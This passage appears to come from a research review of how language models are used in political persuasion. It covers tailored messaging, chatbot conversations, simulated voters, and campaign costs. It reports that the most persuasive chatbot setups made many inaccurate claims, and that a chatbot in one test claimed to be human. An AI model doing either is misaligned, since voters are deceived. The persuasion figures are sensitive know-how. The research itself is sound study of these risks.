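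*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) reports less encouraging results from a similar test during the 2020 presidential campaign. An algorithm chose one of five anti-Biden advertisements for each participant, and the study compared its choices with random ones. The algorithm's choices had an effect in some groups but no significant effect on average, even though choosing at random should be easier to beat than showing everyone the best advertisement.

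Real campaigns often have a good idea of which advertisement is best. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an archive of 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. A campaign that already runs such tests would use tailoring to improve on its best advertisement, not on a random one.

### Messages matched to personality

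Psychologists have reported more success tailoring messages to personality than political scientists have tailoring them to age and party. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues reported four studies with 1,788 people in total and concluded that personalized messages were more influential. In one study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for opposite personalities, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet".

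The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the advertisement for extraverts. Each standard deviation of extraversion went with a preference 0.40 standard deviations stronger (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.63). Preferences also varied with openness and conscientiousness, but not with agreeableness. When the researchers repeated the study with 471 people, the figure for extraversion fell to 0.29.

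Neither version included a generic advertisement, and preferring one advertisement to another doesn't show that either would sell a phone. The political test in the same paper has a similar weakness. In that test, 192 people each divided 100 points among appeals for climate action that invoked different moral values, such as loyalty and fairness. Someone who already supports climate action could give most of the points to the loyalty appeal without changing her mind. Later studies in the paper measured effectiveness in other ways.

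In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found in four studies that matching political advertisements to personality had small effects. To show what these could mean in an election, they simulated 100,000 people and counted how many rated an advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point scale of persuasiveness. Improving the match from typical to perfect raised the count by 2,490. Simchon and colleagues describe these additional people as persuaded, but the ratings only show that they would call the advertisement persuasive, and some may already have agreed with it.

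*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarizes experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality as it asked people for charitable donations. These changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic it seemed, but had no consistent effect on how much they gave.

Teeny and Matz argue that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected to find no gain, because their messages were tailored to simple demographic traits instead of rich psychological ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answer that traits such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns actually have this information. A voter file lists Ruth's age and perhaps her party, but not how extraverted she is. This is a good reply for most campaigns today, but it may not hold in the future, because researchers can already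 estimate personality from Facebook likes and other digital traces. Personality research still needs a large experiment that compares personality-matched messages with a good generic one and measures opinions before and after.

### Conversations with and without personal data

In a conversation, the model can learn about Ruth from what she tells it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared this with written messages in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view in one of four ways:

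- a generic message
- a message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn interview in which it encouraged the participant to find reasons to change position.

The researchers expected the effects to increase in that order. Instead, the generic message, the tailored message and the argumentative conversation were about equally persuasive, and the interview was often the weakest. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and the experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. If a generic message moves opinion by 3 points, a tailored one would therefore have to be at least 50% more effective for the difference to be reliably detected.

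*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find a gain of that size. In the experiment, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than when the opponent was a person without it (95 percent interval 26 to 161 percent). When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22 percent higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

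Testing whether the personal information made the difference requires comparing the two GPT-4 groups directly, because one result can be significant and the other not even when the groups don't differ significantly from each other. The original article reported that the direct comparison was significant too. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and that the difference between the two groups was not significant.

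The corrected estimate is that personal information raised the odds of reaching a given level of agreement by 49 percent, with an interval from −3 to +128 percent. If half of the participants would reach that level without tailoring, the estimate implies that about 60 percent would reach it with tailoring, though the true share could be anywhere from 49 to 69 percent. The experiment is therefore compatible with either a large gain or no gain.

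Even the large estimate is hard to apply to voters because participants had to defend an assigned side in a debate. Their opinions tended to move toward that side in every condition except debates against GPT-4 when it had personal information about them. Some of GPT-4's advantage may have come from preventing people from persuading themselves. Ruth would have no assigned side to defend when reading a leaflet or asking a chatbot about farm policy.

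Distinguishing a small gain from no gain required a much larger experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, recruited 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Some models received a participant's initial opinion and written explanation of it. In some versions, they also received nine other facts about the participant, including age, party and ideology.

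The researchers used this information in three ways. They put it in the prompt, trained models on earlier conversations that included it, and trained a separate program to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would most persuade that participant. Taken together, these methods added 0.43 points (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5 percent. No method added more than 1 point in any study.

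This result is consistent with most of the earlier ones. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain, but there may still have been a small one, because an experiment that can reliably detect only differences of 1.5 points or more will usually miss a gain of 0.43.

A model without personal data could still adapt to what the participant said, so the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of having data about Ruth before the conversation starts. The small figure supports the idea that conversation makes it less important to guess Ruth's concerns from her religion and income.

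### Persuasive power that does not come from tailoring

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much other changes added to the persuasive effect. The gains in this table can't simply be added together, because the comparisons have different starting points.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
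| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a program pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The most persuasive combinations moved opinion by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They worked mainly by making many factual claims, about 22 per conversation instead of the usual 6. About 30 percent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. A campaign using them would therefore have more reason to worry about its chatbot's accuracy than about the quality of its voter file.

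The large advantage of conversation contradicts the result from Argyle and colleagues, and a likely explanation is the length of the conversations. The British participants talked with the model for nine minutes on average, while participants in the Argyle study spent a few minutes at most, so the model had less time to present evidence.

Even without tailoring, models also do well against professionals. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested GPT-4 against political consultants in an experiment with 4,955 Americans. GPT-4's untailored messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and by 2.4 when arguing against one. Telling GPT-4 to write in the language of the reader's own party, a simple way of tailoring by segment, produced no significant further gain. Participants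 could identify the party it was imitating only 46 percent of the time, so the imitation may have been too weak to test tailoring well.

Advertising research shows a similar pattern. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to choose between consumer advertisements written for particular personalities by a language model and by humans. Participants chose the model's version 51 percent of the time. In a second study with 800 people, the advertisements used general persuasion principles such as authority and scarcity, and participants chose the model's version 59 percent of the time. Both studies compared model-written advertisements with human-written ones, so neither measured the gain from tailoring.

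Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven leading models of 2025 with standard campaign advertising, using 19,145 participants. In the first of two experiments, some people chatted with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video advertisement making the same case, or an unrelated video. The conversation raised the share of people in favor by 20.3 percentage points (standard error 0.9), and the advertisement raised it by 13.5 (standard error 1.3).

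The evidence on their other issue, the minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers used the result of an earlier study instead. After adjusting for differences between the participants, they estimated an effect of 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the models. Their second experiment had no advertisement, and the effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

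These effects are on a different scale from the 8.5 points in the British experiment, so the much larger numbers can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues counted everyone who ended up in favor of a position. A participant who moves from neutral to slightly in favor counts fully, although she might move only 10 points on a 100-point scale.

The models persuaded people more than the advertisement did, but this also does not show whether tailoring helped, because the researchers did not randomly give some models personal information and withhold it from others. They had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, including asking about the participant's situation and responding directly to what the participant had said. But they did not assign these strategies at random, and a model might adapt more to someone who is already receptive. The models' advantage could also have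 simpler causes, such as the amount of argument they presented. The median conversation in the first experiment contained 614 words from the chatbot, several times as many as anyone can speak in a one-minute video.

Chen and colleagues could not reproduce one of the main British findings: the same instruction to rely on facts and evidence gave no overall advantage. The instruction helped the Claude models and Grok but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. If the best instructions differ this much between models, the small gain from personal data might also differ in newer models.

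### Why the results still differ

Weak baselines and ratings that do not measure persuasion explain only some of the disagreement between studies. Tappin's team found a gain from tailoring of up to 70 percent over the best single advertisement, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 5 percent over a generic conversation.

Tappin's team chose among finished advertisements using data from thousands of viewers on how people with different traits had reacted to each. A model given only a list of Ruth's traits writes to her without such data. The British researchers did train a program on more than 56,000 real conversations, but it chose among replies that a model had produced from the same instructions, and those replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. A campaign that tested very different messages on many real people might therefore gain more than one that gave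 a model its voter file.

The choice of issue also matters. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, tailored messages persuaded 1.7 points more than the generic message on digital privacy, although this could be chance, and 4.7 points less on sanctions against China. Tappin's team and Argyle's each studied only two issues, so their results could have been quite different with another two. The average over 707 issues is a safer guide to what a campaign should expect, though results on any one issue could be much better or worse.

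Combining the results of published experiments does not yet show whether tailored messages persuade more. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly used personalization, so its combined results are about persuasion by language models in general.

Later research remains mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals personalized for the wrong person did consistently worse than either kind.

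### From a survey to a campaign

Researchers pay people in survey experiments for their attention. The British participants could collect their fee after two turns of conversation but continued for seven on average, which suggests that many were interested. However, they had already agreed to take a survey, and most voters never ask a chatbot to argue with them about politics.

This could make the experiments underestimate the effect of tailoring. If Ruth throws away generic leaflets but reads one that mentions corn prices, the tailored leaflet has an advantage that an experiment can't measure if it puts both in front of her.

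Errors in a campaign's data, however, reduce the gain from tailoring. Suppose tailoring gains g points when the campaign has a voter's traits right and loses l points when it has them wrong. Tailoring then helps on average only if the share of voters with correct data is greater than l ÷ (g + l). The British estimate for g is 0.43 points. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, generic messages beat wrongly tailored ones by 3.1 points, which can serve as l. Because this gain is so much smaller than the loss, the data would have to be right for about 88 percent of voters. The real threshold may be lower, since the two figures come from different kinds of experiments and a campaign's errors would often be less drastic than a wholly false profile.

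Voters may also know that someone is trying to persuade them. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings about political advertisements tailored to their personality, but the advertisements kept a persuasive advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more success with warnings before conversations with a chatbot. That experiment concerns the general persuasive power of chatbots, so warnings may work better against that larger effect than against the smaller effect of tailoring.

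In most of these experiments, participants hear one side's case and then answer the survey questions, but during an election Ruth might hear from both campaigns on the same day. If both campaigns use equally persuasive models, much of the effect could cancel out.

The effects also fade. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the British experiment retained 36 to 42 percent of their original change in opinion. If the gain from tailoring fades at the same rate, it would fall from 0.43 points to less than 0.2 within a month.

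None of these experiments measured whether people voted differently. Argyle and colleagues asked participants whether they would support a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for, and found effects about as large as those on opinions. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with real candidates, in which about six minutes with a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters an average of 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale of support. This does not mean that 3.9 percent of them would change their vote, because someone who moves from 5 to 9 on that scale will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

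Evidence from actual voting has a different weakness. The alumni magazine On Wisconsin reports on a study of more than 10,000 people across the United States, led by Young Mie Kim of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Those who saw vote-suppressing advertisements on Facebook were 1.9 percent less likely to vote than those who did not. But the advertisers chose whom to reach and may have chosen people who were already less likely to vote. Even if the advertisements did reduce turnout, the study compared people who saw them with people who saw none, so it can't show whether a single message for everyone would have had the same effect.

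## Tests of whether simulated voters can pick the better message

Language models are fairly good at predicting which messages will persuade Americans more on average. Tailoring messages requires predicting which ones work better on one segment than on another, and there is much less evidence that the models can do that. A campaign that used simulated voters to match messages to segments could easily do worse than one that sent everybody the same message.

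### What people think and what would change it

A campaign can know a segment's opinion without knowing what would change it. If 90 percent of a segment already supports a bill, even a perfect message can add at most 10 points. If half of another segment opposes the bill on religious grounds, a message about its low cost may do nothing, and a poll that asked only whether people were for or against the bill would not show their reasons.

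Experts can misjudge how much a message will persuade people. In *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022), 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages promoting masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. All three groups overestimated the effects, especially on Democrats, whom the messages hardly moved. The forecasters may have assumed that people who liked masks would respond well to messages promoting them, but those people had little room to become more supportive.

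An unchecked prediction from a language model is no better than the reactions Simulmatics assumed, but researchers can now check such predictions against many randomized experiments.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether a model that reproduces people's answers also predicts what changes them. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small, older language models simulated each participant's answers. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, only slightly more than the 23 to 24 points for ordinary statistical models fitted to human answers. But the language models' estimates of how much the messages and exercises changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, twice the error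 of the statistical models.

Predicted treatment effects were only slightly more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic (a correlation of .10). Some of that mismatch is probably noise, since the average country had only about 80 participants per message. Noise is a harder explanation to defend for the prompt results. When Li and Ji showed the models how similar people had answered, the simulated answers became more realistic in all three models, but the predicted effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. A campaign that adjusted its prompts until the simulated voters matched its polls might well have chosen this prompt.

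The models also tied actions too closely to beliefs. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated with taking action on it at only .11. In one model's simulated data, the correlation ranged from .39 to .75, depending on the prompt. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to reverse their argument, the predicted effects on beliefs generally fell, as they should have, but the predicted effects on action followed no consistent pattern. These results give campaigns reason to be especially wary of simulations that predict who will turn out or donate after reading a message.

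### How often the simulation has to be right

The largest possible gain from tailoring assumes that the campaign knows the best message for every segment. If it relies on a simulation, it gets the effect of whichever message the simulation picks. Write c(g) for the message picked for segment g, and keep w(g) for the segment's share of voters and e(g,m) for the effect of message m. The gain is then

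G = Σ w(g) × e(g,c(g)) − [the best single message's Σ w(g) × e(g,m)].

If every pick is right, this equals the largest possible gain. Otherwise it is smaller, and it can be negative.

Suppose there are two segments of equal size and two messages:

| | Effect on rural voters | Effect on city voters |
|---|---|---|
| Message about farm prices | 3 points | 1 point |
| Message about rents | 1 point | 3 points |

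Either message, sent to everyone, moves opinion by an average of 2 points, while perfect tailoring moves it by 3. If the simulation picks the right message for a segment with probability p, the average effect is 3p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. When p is 0.6, the effect is 2.2 points, which is 0.2 more than a single message achieves. When p is 0.5, tailoring gains nothing, and when p is 0.4, it moves opinion 0.2 points less than a single message.

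For tailoring to help, the simulation has to be right more often if one message is better overall. In the earlier example, a message about food prices moved rural voters by 6 points and city voters by 2, while a message about jobs moved them by 3 and 4. Sending everyone the food message gains an average of 4 points. If the simulation picks the better message for each group with probability p, tailoring gains an average of 2.5 + 2.5p points, which exceeds 4 only when p is above 0.6. In the first example, an accuracy of 0.6 was enough to gain 0.2 points.

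A model can also predict average effects well and still be useless for tailoring messages. In the first example, a model that ignores segments will pick the same message for both, so it will be right for one and wrong for the other, and its p will be exactly 0.5. The evidence on average effects therefore mostly bears on whether a model can find one good message for everyone.

### Predicting the average effect

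The best-known evidence that simulated voters can pick the better message comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants, and used GPT-4 to simulate how people would respond in each condition. The predicted effects had a correlation of .85 with the real ones, which was at least as accurate as human forecasts. For unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 could not have read about, the correlation was .90.

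If predicted and real effects both follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of r ranks two randomly chosen effects correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of .85 gives about 82 percent, and one of only .31 is enough for 60 percent.

But a campaign chooses among messages on the same issue, and a high correlation across many experiments may not help it choose. Suppose two messages about taxes move opinion by 1 and 2 points, and two about an obscure trade rule move it by 9 and 10. A model that predicts 2, 1, 10 and 9 picks the worse message both times. Its predictions still have a correlation of .97 with the truth, because it correctly predicts that people are easier to move on the obscure subject.

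*Nature* published an expanded version of the research in 2026. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that GPT-4 was often good at ranking treatments but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every effect doesn't change which message ranks first, but it doubles the apparent gain from tailoring, so a campaign might pay for separate messages that aren't worth the extra cost. Combining the model's predictions with people's forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

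Models newer than GPT-4 may do better. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. In studies the models had not seen, the best one's predictions matched the distribution of human responses 36 percent better. This is promising, but Li and Ji's results are a reason not to assume that its predictions of treatment effects improved as much.

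Models can sometimes predict people's behavior in addition to their survey answers. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that a model predicted the results of 276 experiments in real settings with 78 percent accuracy. The experiments came from well-known economics research, so the model's training data may have included some of the results. The model was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The 1960 decision about Kennedy's religion was much more like these than like a typical economics question.

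### The professionals a simulation would replace

A campaign that doesn't use simulated voters usually relies on its consultants, who are poor judges of which messages persuade. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested 172 messages that practitioners had used on 21 issues, such as legalizing marijuana and canceling student debt. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the researchers measured the messages' effects on 23,167 people, then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects.

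Both groups did barely better than chance at identifying effective messages, even though 91 percent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing them. Practitioners with more experience or expertise in an issue did no better than the others. The test measured how well people judged average effects, and it is hard to see why the same people would do better at judging which message suits which segment.

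GPT-4's correlation of .85 doesn't show that it is far better than a consultant, because the two were tested on different material. The 172 messages were all real attempts to persuade, so many were probably about equally good, and a model might also struggle to rank them. The experiments that GPT-4 predicted covered a wider range of treatments. A fair comparison would have models and consultants rank the same campaign messages.

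Political scientists' theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive are not much help either. In their archive of advertising experiments run by campaigns, Hewitt, Broockman and Coppock found that common theories had limited power, which varied with the context. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, concludes that campaigners should worry far more about persuading everyone than about fine-tuning messages for different groups. That fits the small measured gains from tailoring and suggests that simulated voters may be most useful for helping to find one good message.

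### Differences between segments

Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted effects broadly well across American demographic groups, with somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. But a model can predict effects well within each group without capturing how the groups differ. Suppose ten messages move Republicans by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points, and move Democrats by almost the same amounts. If a model predicts the national average for both groups, its predictions will correlate very strongly with the actual effects in each group, but they won't help decide which group should get which message.

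A campaign that tailors its messages needs to predict interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message works better on the young than on the old. *The AI interviewer* describes research by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. Many interactions in psychology have nothing to do with demographic groups, so 47 percent is not an estimate of p. But the gap suggests that a model's success at reproducing average effects is a poor guide to its success at reproducing how those effects vary.

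Evidence on how groups rate particular messages is closer to what a campaign needs. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compares how stimulating real and simulated people found a set of videos. Ratings from real older and younger people did not differ significantly, but in two models the younger simulated people gave higher ratings. Real women gave significantly higher ratings than real men, and this difference was too small among the simulated people. A campaign relying on these models might have made separate videos for the young and the old unnecessarily and overlooked a difference between men and women.

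Personal profiles helped in that study, but only a little. When the researchers shuffled the profiles so that each simulated person had somebody else's traits, agreement with the real ratings fell from 0.14, which was already very low, to 0.02.

Models make similar mistakes about groups' opinions. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) finds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) finds that assigning every group the survey's average answer would be more accurate than using the models' group-specific answers. If the same were true of persuasion, a campaign would do better to send every segment the message with the best average effect.

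Personas can also change how models react to the style of a message. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had six small models rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. Half the tweets used a slogan, name-calling, loaded language or an appeal to fear.

| Persona | Tweets without these techniques | Tweets with them |
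|---|---|---|
| Typical social media user | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.4 | 3.4 |

This table doesn't justify recommending loaded language for conservatives and plain language for liberals, because the study had no human readers to compare with the models, and the two sets of tweets may have differed in what they argued as well as how. In news articles, the gap between left- and right-leaning personas was about half as large for passages using the techniques. Antelmi and colleagues also point out that endorsing a message is not evidence that it changed anyone's mind. The models may have learned either a stereotype about who likes crude propaganda or a real difference between voters, and a campaign can't tell which from the ratings.

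### Why simulated people react differently

A randomized experiment works because the people who see one message are, on average, like those who see another. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that in a simulation these groups can differ even if every persona prompt is identical. The prompt gives a few traits, and the model fills in the rest from the other text it is given, including the message.

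A prompt might describe Ruth only as a rural Protestant woman with a low income. The model may then answer as a farmer if she reads a leaflet about corn subsidies, but as a mother of three if she reads one about school buses. The difference between the two answers would come partly from the leaflets and partly from simulating two different women. Adding traits to the prompt that matter to both the message and the outcome reduces this bias, but adding less relevant ones helps inconsistently and sometimes makes it worse.

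This problem is probably worse for tailored messages, because they describe the people they are meant for. A leaflet that opens with "As a farmer, you know what diesel costs" makes the model more likely to answer as a farmer. The simulation could then show a large gain from tailoring even though the leaflet had only changed which kind of voter the model was simulating.

Simulated people may also be too easy to influence. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which people rated a statement about immigration or oil, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. They gave 12 models the demographic traits and personality scores of 341 real participants. The simulated participants generally changed their ratings more than the real ones did and moved more consistently toward the ratings they saw. The simulations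 only weakly matched which individuals changed their ratings and by how much.

These were openly available models, some very small, and the participants saw other people's ratings rather than a campaign's arguments. The result is most relevant to simulated focus groups, where several personas talk to each other. If each persona changes its opinion too easily, the group will tend to agree, and the campaign may think it has found a message nobody objects to.

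### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies measures p for political messages matched to segments by simulated voters. Researchers could measure it by repeating the 2022 experiment by Tappin's team, using simulated viewers in the first phase to choose an advertisement for each trait and real people in the second to test those choices. The results would show whether simulation produces any gain, and how much of the gain from real viewers' data it could match.

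A single campaign could use simulated voters for years without learning whether they were helping, because it would need a very large experiment to measure the gain. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. To measure the 0.2-point gain from the first example with a margin of error of 0.2 points, the campaign would need about 120,000 people in each group. Asking people's opinions before the message as well as after would reduce that number, but it would still be very large.

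*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) proposes a reasonable standard for companies that sell such simulations. A company must show that an intervention changes simulated answers the same way it changes human ones, with separate evidence for each subgroup that a decision affects. Showing only that simulated voters match a poll does not meet this standard.

### When to ask real people

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) gives political parties practical advice on using simulated focus groups for now. In an ordinary focus group, a moderator leads a discussion among about six to ten people. The advice depends first on what the party wants to learn.

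Novelli and colleagues say that a party needs a group of real people led by a human, even when little is at stake, if it wants to understand how voters form and justify their views together. Simulated participants tend to be agreeable, drift away from their assigned personas and leave out minority views. Novelli told Karpas, in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), that language models are good at average behavior but bad at outliers, who can be very important in shifting other people's opinions.

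If the party only wants to compare messages or test how they would hold up under different conditions, simulation can help. How much contact with real people it needs then depends on the cost of being wrong:

| Stakes | Example | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning | A rough shortlist of slogans | Personas alone, or personas based on data about real voters |
| Limited and mostly reversible | Drafting answers to common questions | Personas based on real data, preferably checked with a few people |
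| High | Paid advertising or targeting | A simulation checked with people, plus live groups or experiments before deciding what to use |

Novelli and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary party that has three messages for swing voters. Simulated voters prefer message A, rank B second and show little interest in C. In three live groups, B then gets the strongest emotional response, and people doubt A for reasons that did not come up in the simulation. The party chooses B, uses simulated groups to look for weaknesses an opponent might attack, and tests the revised version on real people before buying advertisements.

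The party was right to check the simulation with live groups, but they could correct only mistakes about the messages they were shown. If C was the best message and the party dropped it after the simulation, nobody would find out. Using simulation to narrow a list is safest when it removes only messages that also look bad for some other reason, or when the party includes a few of the rejected messages in the live test.

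Three live groups also can't measure small differences in persuasion. They contain at most about thirty people. Even if those people were a random sample and answered separately, the margin of error for their average opinion would be about 9 points on a 100-point scale. In practice, they are volunteers who influence one another. Live groups are useful for finding out whether a message is confusing or offensive, but a party needs a randomized experiment to choose between two decent messages. Under the advice, an experiment is an optional alternative, but it should arguably be required.

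Because simulations are cheap, factions in a party may also be tempted to keep running them until one supports the message they already wanted. Novelli and colleagues call this "results shopping". If a simulation picked between two messages at random, a faction that ran it five times would have a 97 percent chance of getting its preferred answer at least once. Keeping a record of every run would make results shopping easier to spot. Novelli and colleagues also recommend that one team commission the simulation and another interpret it.

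They also worry that parties will forget how to learn from real voters. A simulation takes hours and live groups take weeks, so strategists under pressure will tend to choose the simulation. After several elections, they may be out of practice at telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm. Practitioners predict persuasion badly, so losing some of their intuition might do little harm when they compare messages. It would matter more when a new issue appears and the party doesn't yet know what to ask.

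Novelli and colleagues would forbid three uses even if the simulations were accurate: designing attacks by simulating another party's voters, discouraging targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation. The first ban seems too broad, since campaigns legitimately try to win over their opponents' supporters, and an attack can be truthful. The other two bans are easier to defend, and a model can help with the uses they cover without writing anything. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such a post might still help somebody choose the most damaging one from a list.

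## What campaigns pay and what they used in 2026

A campaign can now test twenty messages on 480 simulated voter types for about $100, but persuading just one real voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75 by the best available estimate, nearly all of it spent getting the voter to start talking. Campaigns used both simulated voters and chatbots in the 2026 midterms, but most of the evidence on how well they worked comes from the people who sold or bought them.

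### The price of a simulation

Simulmatics's study of Black voters cost a little under $70,000 at the time, which is nearly $600,000 in 2020 dollars and roughly $750,000 at 2026 prices. The price included no interviewing because the company reused old polls. A small group of social scientists and programmers delivered the study more than a year after the company opened in February 1959. Once the table of opinions was in place, the Kennedy reports took only weeks.

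A campaign testing twenty messages on the same 480 types today, asking ten times each because a model's answers vary, would need 480 × 20 × 10 = 96,000 answers. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. If each answer takes 500 tokens, including the persona prompt and the message, the job would take 48 million tokens.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million tokens that the model read and $10 per million that it wrote. If the model reads 450 of the 500 tokens and writes 50, the simulation costs $54 for reading and $48 for writing, or $102 in total. Many models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, and a thousand tokens of it per answer would add $960.

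Real people cost much more. Morris and colleagues' estimate for their 15,000 interviews works out at about $4.50 each, which gives the following comparison:

| Way to test twenty messages | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Simulation, 96,000 short answers | $100 |
| Simulation with hidden reasoning | $1,060 |
| Survey experiment, 500 real people per message | $45,000 |
| Real interviews in place of all 96,000 simulated answers | $430,000 |

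A focus group of perhaps eight people usually costs several thousand dollars for recruitment, a moderator and payments to the participants. It could not get through twenty messages in one evening.

The prices in the table are for different things. The $45,000 experiment would measure average opinion after each message to within about 2 points on a 100-point scale, so it could still miss small differences between messages. Paying for more participants would reduce its errors, while adding more simulated voters would do little to reduce the simulation's errors.

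Writing leaflets with a language model costs even less than simulating voters. A 300-word leaflet takes about 400 tokens, so one for each of the 480 types would cost under $2 at GPT-5's price. But someone should read them before they go out, which would take 40 hours at five minutes each. This may be why campaigns' reported savings are modest. Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with technology, claims that AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising appeals in 2024 by a third, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*.

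### The cost of persuading one voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) also estimated the cost of delivering the message. They ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total, then bought advertisements to find out how many people would talk to a political chatbot.

In the first experiment, some people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or claimed to be human.

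The second experiment used a newer model, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and three issues: immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbots again did no better than the videos, and the videos did slightly better on one of the two measures.

To turn these effects into costs, Chen and colleagues divided the price of reaching a person by the lasting 5-point effect. They tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot:

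| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

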